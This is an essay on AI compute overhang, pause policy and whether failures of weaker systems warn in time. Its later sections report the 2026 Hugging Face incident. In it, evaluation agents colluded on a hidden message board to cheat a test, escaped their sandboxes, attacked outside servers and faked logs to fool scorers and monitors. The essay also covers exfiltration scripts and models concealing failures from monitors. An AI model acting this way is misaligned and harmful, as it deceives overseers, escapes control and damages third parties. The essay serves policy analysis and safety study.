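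Anyone who wants bigger training runs now for the sake of a slower takeoff has to believe that powerful AI will not arrive while budgets are still rising. Gloor thought nobody could be confident of that in May 2023, when most of the growth in spending was still to come. One could instead accept disaster if AI comes early in exchange for better odds if it comes later. Gloor doubts that trade-off because slowing too late is irreversible, while slowing too early may do little damage. He adds that algorithms would keep improving even under perfect limits on training runs. Developers therefore can't hold AI just below a dangerous level indefinitely, and they gain more time by slowing down somewhat earlier.

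### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan has calculated what happens when a company pauses research while compute keeps growing, then resumes with its usual share of compute. He uses the same 18-month scenario, in which growth in compute alone doubles research speed every 12 months. To isolate the effect of the overhang, he assumes that safety research yields nothing.

Say the company pauses at month z for δ months. A later capability level that it would have reached at month t now arrives at month t*, where

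2^(t*/12) = 2^(t/12) + C, with C = 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1)

C stands for the research the company missed during the pause and has to make up. A 12-month pause at the start makes C equal to 1 and moves the end of takeoff from month 18 to month 23.2. The delay is only about five months because active development takes 11.2 months instead of 18. The company works at twice its normal pace when it resumes and at about 1.35 times its normal pace when it finishes.

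In Gan's calculation, this rapid catch-up, which people fear, makes catastrophe less likely. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the company's starting model is fairly safe. Moving faster through the later levels removes 0.201 of state hazard. Total hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. If compute stood still during the pause, there would be no catch-up, and the pause would raise the probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

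A later pause keeps the company on a more dangerous model. By month 12.8, the current model's state hazard is nearly ten times its starting level, and a 12-month pause starting then adds as much hazard as the catch-up removes. A pause that starts any later makes catastrophe more likely. When Gan assumes that takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, an early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 points, and only pauses that start after month 30 raise it.

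These figures come from a version in which researchers learn nothing useful at any speed, so they can't be used to assess the complaint that catch-up leaves too little time to study the intermediate models. They show only that an overhang is not harmful in itself if the danger builds up with time and each advance carries a fixed risk.

### When haste is dangerous

Gan notes that the catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise. For example, the early pause becomes harmful if the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed.

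Gan's scenario splits the hazard at full speed equally between state and step at every level. If the pace after the pause is r times the normal pace, the state hazard at a level is divided by r and the step hazard is multiplied by r. The total changes from 1 + 1 to 1/r + r, which is greater than 2 whenever r differs from 1. Gan gives no figure for this case, but his formulas imply that, if the step hazard at full speed is the same as before, the early pause adds 0.287 of step hazard while the catch-up removes 0.201 of state hazard. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 75 percent to nearly 78. The pause raises the probability only if the monthly step hazard grows faster than roughly the 1.6th power of speed, and nobody has measured the exponent.

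A company can also avoid the haste by following its original full-speed path at the original pace, with every advance exactly a year late. Gan calls this a replay. After a year of growth in compute, the replay takes one eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and the spare compute can serve customers or go to safety research. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes in his main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research compute to safety, followed by a replay, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research yields nothing, the pause raises the probability by 0.7 points, the same as a pause without any growth in compute. The danger from an overhang therefore depends heavily on whether regulators can control the pace after the pause as well as during it.

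### Would the chips really pile up?

A pause mainly delays powerful AI, and the jump in capability is a side effect. If powerful AI would otherwise have arrived in two years, a three-year pause gives the world at least one extra year before it arrives. To argue that the pause does more harm than good, someone has to show that the shorter takeoff does more harm than the extra time does good. The argument also requires the pause to make the takeoff much shorter. If the takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, and companies need two years to make use of the compute stored up during one, researchers lose no time with the advanced models.

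The stock of chips may also grow more slowly during a pause. Chip makers invest in new designs and factories because they expect AI companies to buy the chips. If those companies can't train larger models, some of that investment will go elsewhere and fewer people will enter the field. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* describes other ways AI progress leads to more progress: new models bring in revenue, attract talented researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A pause weakens all of these, which makes full catch-up less realistic. Gan's calculation leaves out these effects because it assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does.

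The overhang argument is strongest against limited pauses, which governments are more likely to agree to than a halt to nearly all AI research. Under a cap on the largest training runs, companies would still buy chips to serve customers with existing models, and those purchases alone could keep chip makers investing. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms with smaller experiments. A halt to nearly all research would leave a smaller stock of chips and improved algorithms to use when it ended.

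### Speed might not use it up either

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, argue that even a world already using all its chips could face a sudden jump. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms and chip designs. The same hardware could soon run a thousand AIs smarter and much faster than people. They see plenty of room for such improvements because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb.

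Training also leaves hardware free when it ends. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8, so the training chips would be enough to run 1,250 copies. Davidson made a similar calculation for a future AI that could do all the work of AI researchers. In his example, the chips used to train it could run the network 40 million times a second. Even if it needed a thousand runs to match one second of a researcher's thinking, those chips could do the work of 40,000 researchers working without a break.

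Davidson thought these artificial researchers might make software progress ten times as fast. They could then make training 10,000 times as efficient in a year without new chips, which he compared to going nearly all the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In his toy example, one AI spends three months writing three papers, and the results let the same hardware run two AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Data on image-recognition algorithms put the real world close to the line between these two cases. Davidson thought the best reason to doubt such an acceleration was the need for large experiments, because more researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same chips.

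That constraint gives some support to the case for early arrival, since fewer chips would mean fewer copies of the AI and fewer experiments. But it only makes the jump smaller. A company that hurried to use up today's spare compute would still leave ideas undiscovered, and its own AI would then find them. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that building stronger models as early as possible doesn't by itself teach anyone how to make them safe.

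### Other technologies

Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies to learn how likely one would be for AI. Many technologies depend on one especially important input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. If the overhang argument is right, there should be a burst of unusually fast progress when people stop developing such a technology while its input keeps improving, and then start again. He found no examples of overhang.

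*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* describes two doubtful cases of catch-up growth. Land speed records showed some, but it didn't last, and few people have ever tried hard to break them. The United States navy may have followed a similar pattern between the world wars, although the navies of the other great powers did not. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels, so a burst of shipbuilding is weak evidence of stored-up technology.

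This is modest evidence against full catch-up. Before the search, Stein-Perlman doubted that there were any good analogues, meaning technologies in which an input like training compute grew steadily until something outside the field halted its use. If almost no technology has gone through such a halt, the absence of overhangs in the record is weaker evidence than it seems. AI also differs from technologies such as ships and racing cars because a finished model can run in thousands of copies and help design its successor.

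## What happened to the overhang as compute grew?

Altman made his case for short timelines in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI companies have moved quickly since. According to his argument, that speed should have used up the spare compute. Companies would then have to wait for new chips, and progress would become slower and smoother. His argument doesn't include a date for this, so its defenders can say the slowdown is still to come. But if the argument is right, companies should at least have been finding it harder to add compute by late 2026.

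### Compute, spending and chips

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their best models. If the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch estimated in 2023 continued, the largest training run of September 2026 used about 128 times as much compute as the largest run of March 2023. Spending and chip sales are easier to track.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the biggest builders of data centres, made about $250 billion of capital investments in 2024, based on figures in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Mint put their 2025 total at over $400 billion. By the end of April 2026, they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By the end of October, Fitzgerald put their plans for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter,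 84 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of this money goes into AI, but most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites.

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has grown even faster. The table uses the company's release for autumn 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and the newest results, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

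| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Growth over a year earlier | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | | about $31 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | $51.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $107.6 billion |

The largest sites have grown too. In September 2026 Epoch ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. OpenAI and Nvidia have announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, more than ten times as much, though spread over several sites.

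Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon (the money left after running costs and investment) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. The four big spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after they reported their results. Investors' unease may mean that the spending limit Gloor described is getting closer, but that limit had not stopped anyone by the end of 2026. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

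### Did AI's success create the chip supply?

The overhang argument assumes that hardware keeps improving whether or not AI does. That was reasonable when most people bought Nvidia's chips to play games. By October 2026, about 93 percent of the company's revenue came from data centres, whose owners were buying chips mostly because AI had become useful.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that "we've entered the virtuous cycle of AI", with more AI companies in more industries needing ever more compute. In April 2026, Google's cloud business had over $460 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled, nearly double the figure three months before. Google credited demand for AI for the growth in its cloud sales. Nvidia orders parts years ahead because it expects such customers to keep buying, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to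 $390 billion in two quarters.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years regardless of AI progress, while budgets double every year if AI keeps improving and stay flat otherwise. After four years of rapid progress, companies would have 64 times as much compute as they started with. After a four-year halt, they would have four times as much. Assuming 64-fold growth during the halt would therefore overestimate the overhang by a factor of 16. Investors could return as soon as the halt ended, but the missing compute would arrive gradually because chip factories take years to build.

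This means that rapid AI progress adds to the stock of compute it is supposed to use up. Better algorithms have not left chips idle either. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. Companies responded by spending more, since a better model was worth more to them than a cheaper one.

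### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In early 2024, news outlets reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to build chip factories. Critics thought this contradicted his essay, since abundant chips would make takeoff faster.

His defenders replied that having more chips before takeoff would not necessarily make takeoff faster, because chips are dangerous only if they lie idle until someone suddenly finds a use for all of them. If every new chip went straight into an AI data centre, developers would see what each increase in compute did and could react before the next one. One defender, who worked on AI chips, added that engineers design them for the kinds of neural network already in use, so a very different and more dangerous AI might not run well on them. Another argued that if useful AI systems were already everywhere, the first AGI would find fewer easy ways to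 gain power.

These replies explain how progress could stay gradual with many chips, but not why it would be more gradual than with fewer. One critic offered two thought experiments. If the next hundred years of research and investment all happened tonight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last about a day. If everyone instead fell asleep for 20 years and then resumed where they left off, AGI would arrive 20 years later and takeoff would be no faster than before. So acceleration does not always make takeoff slower, and delay does not always make it faster. The effect depends on which input holds AI back, and Altman's own argument implied that it was compute.

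One defender claimed that every neglected technology creates an overhang, so pushing all of them forward makes us safer. They later admitted they might have got carried away, and said they would rather half of the $7 trillion went to research on controllable AI.

The supply of chips grew anyway. A critic of the plan later estimated that the compute deals OpenAI signed in 2025 were worth up to $1.5 trillion. Altman's defenders were right that the chips would not lie idle, since Nvidia reported in November 2025 that its cloud chips had sold out. But a company can switch its chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research if it decides that this is worth more, so chips already in use still add to the compute it could put behind a sudden advance.

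### Has progress been smooth?

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the scores of four models that were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch sometimes revises the scores slightly.

| Model | Date | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
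| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch's own trend line, which draws on many more models, has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. This speedup is contrary to what the overhang argument predicted. Progress has been fairly steady at the new rate, however, with no single model taking the index far above its trend, and this is the best evidence in the record for Altman's side. But an average of many tests can hide jumps in particular skills. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, for example, people mainly noticed how good it was at hacking.

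Progress looks less steady inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster over the same period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but regarded that figure as very uncertain.

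If METR is right, moving quickly also brings stronger AI research assistants sooner, which speeds up progress further. METR also found no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would slow Anthropic over the following year, but it had little confidence in this. There are other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

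People have disagreed about whether this was a jump or a steady acceleration. In the spring of 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Mythos might be a sign of acceleration, but warned that it was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but argued that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Even a single jump would fit poorly with the overhang argument, because it would have happened during rapid progress, without a pause in which an overhang could build up.

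### Reasoning models and unused potential

For a few months in late 2024, the predicted slowdown seemed to have arrived. Companies had made models stronger mainly by increasing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on it by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports about Anthropic, writing that the company's largest model had trained well but that Anthropic preferred to use it to improve a smaller model that cost less to run.

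Companies found that they could also improve AI with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were about to base rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs led to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to methods like these.

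In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent since January. Scores on FrontierMath, whose problems take expert mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. These improvements came largely without larger training runs, and Bengio and his coauthors took this as a sign that developers still had clever techniques to discover.

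The overhang in 2024 consisted of undiscovered methods, and two years of racing to train larger models had not used it up. Someone who favours speed could reply that it was lucky the companies found reasoning methods so early. If they had found them in 2030, with far more chips available, the jump might have been much bigger. That is a fair argument against pausing research on methods while chip production continues. It gives less support to going faster in general, because faster progress also brings more chips, and nobody knows which discoveries remain or how much compute will be available when they come.

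Reasoning also made chips more valuable. A model that takes many steps to answer a question uses more compute per question. This gave companies a new reason to buy chips just as larger pretraining runs seemed to be yielding smaller gains. If such discoveries keep coming, companies may never reach a period when they have used up the spare compute and can only wait for more.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

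Anthropic tried the opposite policy on a small scale in late 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies needed to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

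Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which he wrote that this research would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic to recover nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the result of the group's modelling, in which the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. Taken at face value, it means that about 94 percent of a 42-day delay disappears. (The group expects more from Anthropic's other new rule, a 14-day wait before a new model can help with capability research.)

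Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Starting a base model's training six weeks late can delay the model by nearly six weeks but have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, if researchers spend the interval on other work they would have had to do anyway. Anthropic's researchers had plenty to work with, since METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

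The delay should not produce much of a jump either. If compute doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17 percent more of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, a company that gains 17 percent more compute gains little ground.

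The estimate supports the view that companies quickly catch up after a limited pause, but it is a forecast and adds no new observation. Lifland published it on 1 December, before the delayed run had begun. Outsiders may also find it hard to check later because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start. The sceptical writer still accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of two of its models on 9 November.

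### If a long pause began now

Stein-Perlman's two models of what follows a pause, full catch-up and a return to the old rate, make different predictions only if someone pauses. We therefore can't judge which is closer to the truth from three and a half years of almost unbroken growth, or from a few weeks' delay at one company. OpenAI also halted some of its training in 2026, but only briefly and while its rivals carried on. We would need an actual long pause to learn how much compute builds up during one and how fast companies can use it afterwards.

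Whether hardware keeps growing during a pause probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Of Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments, $203 billion falls in the financial year that starts in early 2027, and another $92 billion comes after that. If every frontier company stopped training stronger models in January 2027, many of those chips would probably still get built, and existing customers would keep the data centres busy. Continued hardware growth is therefore a fairly plausible assumption for a pause of a year or so. It is much less plausible for a five-year ban, because Nvidia would have to keep placing orders of this size for customers who could not use the chips to build stronger models.

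## Do earlier, weaker systems give useful warning?

According to the warning argument, it is good to build and release AI systems early, while they are too weak to do lasting harm, because they will fail in some of the same ways as stronger ones. Those failures would show developers what to fix, frighten governments into acting and give institutions time to adapt.

OpenAI used this argument in 2023 to defend releasing its models in steps. Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience from releases. He argued that learning from each release would also leave fewer situations where humanity had only one chance to get things right. He claimed that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to build such models as well as to release them. But he said that safety had to progress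 faster relative to capability, and that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

### How large are the steps?

Lessons from one model carry over to the next only if the two are fairly similar. Google DeepMind plans its safety work on the assumption that they will be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general capability if compute, data and research effort grow gradually. Without such jumps, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions along the way. Sudden improvements are acceptable if they are not too large, frequent or general. For example, a model that unexpectedly becomes good at finding software flaws may still plan too poorly to carry out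 a long attack.

There is fairly good evidence that earlier, weaker systems give useful warning. Average scores across many tests are roughly predictable, although forecasts for a model with ten times the compute can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also looked for single tasks on which a new model went from guessing to over 90 percent. They found only a few, and the two they describe both came after training compute had grown about tenfold or more.

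Some apparent jumps in ability come from how people score tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50 to 90 to 99 percent, its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.1 to 35 to 90 percent. Giving credit for partial success makes the progress look smoother, but Shah and colleagues concede that we usually care whether the model can do the whole task. A ten-step cyberattack either works or fails, so the danger can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skills improve gradually.

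Approximate continuity also puts no limit on speed. If AI takes over AI research, research effort will grow very quickly, and capability could rise sharply in a short time without violating the assumption. People would have little time to notice problems and would need AI to help with the safety work. Shah and colleagues also want to prepare for the worst harms before they happen. Their paper therefore supports learning from each generation of models, but it gives no reason to want new generations sooner.

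### What makes a warning useful?

A useful warning has to come before irreversible harm. Someone has to notice it, people have to understand what caused it, and they need time to act before a more dangerous system arrives. If each of these four conditions held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 percent of warnings would be useful.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best test so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR. They found that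 about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026).

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Artifactory is a service for installing software, which the agents used as a message board.

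| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then rebuilds Artifactory, which wipes the board |
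| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |

### Did it come before irreversible harm?

The damage was serious, but Hugging Face could recover from it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security specialist took a hopeful view because the companies learned of these weaknesses from tests, before criminals had widely adopted similar techniques.

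However, these agents do not seem too weak to do lasting harm. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. The warning argument assumes that early failures will be small because the systems are weak, but the damage in July was limited partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. A later model with the same access might have a more harmful goal.

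The warning came from testing a model with its safeguards reduced, which a company can do without releasing anything and at any pace of development. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. Careful, gradual release might therefore never have revealed the problem to the public.

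### Did anyone notice?

OpenAI noticed parts of the problem several times before the attack, but the people who saw them did not connect them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. When Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch without knowing that the agents were its own. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

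Better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) for misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs but not on these evaluations. The version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Other companies had missed similar failures. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into real organisations. The tests dated back to April, but Anthropic disclosed the breaches only on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar reported that in some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. Meta later disclosed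 that its models had hacked real systems too. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own records, which supports the warning argument.

### Did anyone understand it?

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their test, ExploitGym, worked. They had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the scores. One of the outside investigators had assumed that the agents attacked to steal the test's answers.

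CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the warning argument is right, we should expect lessons like this, and this one would have been difficult to learn from a model that gave up easily.

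Outsiders could check only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the training runs in May and June and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 in API credits on OpenAI's models, which suggests that people already need AI to interpret a warning of this size.

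The public usually learns less than this, and later. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, collected 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median disclosure came 70 days after the incident began and that only 24 percent of disclosures fully explained the root cause. OpenAI did not disclose until September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. By the time the public hears about a failure, the developer may already have moved on to a stronger model.

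Sometimes the developer doesn't understand the failure either. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspected a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions, but was not certain. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers. It wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

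### Was there time to act?

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, early enough to stop an evaluation, but the staff on call judged that they did not need to.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

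The changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which press reports say had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

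Incidents continued at other organisations. In October, agents in a third party's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data.

These pauses show that a warning can make a company stop, even at considerable cost. They also show that, after each warning, the company most needed time without a stronger model to deal with. So anyone who wants fast progress because it produces warnings has to hope that companies will slow down when the warnings come.

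### What did governments do?

The attack alarmed politicians, which fits the warning argument. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The bill was still in committee four months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not cover the breach that prompted it, which began in a structured test of an unreleased model.

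In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. Three senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the main motive was the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. A person who explains a danger in plain words may move politicians more than a technical report.

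On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out that none of this is legally enforceable. Trump signed an executive order the same day that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no obligations on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House also has its own framework for evaluating frontier models, but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

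The November elections may matter more. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what Congress will do with this mandate. Senate Democrats plan to make AI a priority in January. Ted Cruz, a leading Republican, told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). So the attack helped put AI on the agenda, but the new Congress won't meet until almost six months after it.

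### Will later warnings be as clear?

It was fairly easy to tell what the July agents were doing, but stronger models may leave less evidence. The July agents wrote down their actions, boasted on the message board about what they had found, and sometimes objected. One agent called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

Some models already reason about how their testers will grade them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, and its developer would then see fewer failures even though the model was no safer. In July, some agents planted hidden tripwires to observe the grader they thought was watching and reported back to the other agents, even though this could end their own runs. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns against reading human motives such as malice into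 this behaviour. An agent can hide a shortcut because it gains from doing so, without any wish to rebel.

Agents also tried to tamper with their own logs. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the same trick would mislead a person reading the transcript. METR and Redwood later found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

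Correcting misbehaviour can also hide it. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against its monitor may teach it to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Suppose a model fails in 100 ways, 90 visible and 10 hidden, and training removes 90 percent of the visible failures but only 30 percent of the hidden ones. The model now has 9 visible failures and 7 hidden ones. It is much safer than before, but hidden failures have risen from 10 percent to 44 percent of the total, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

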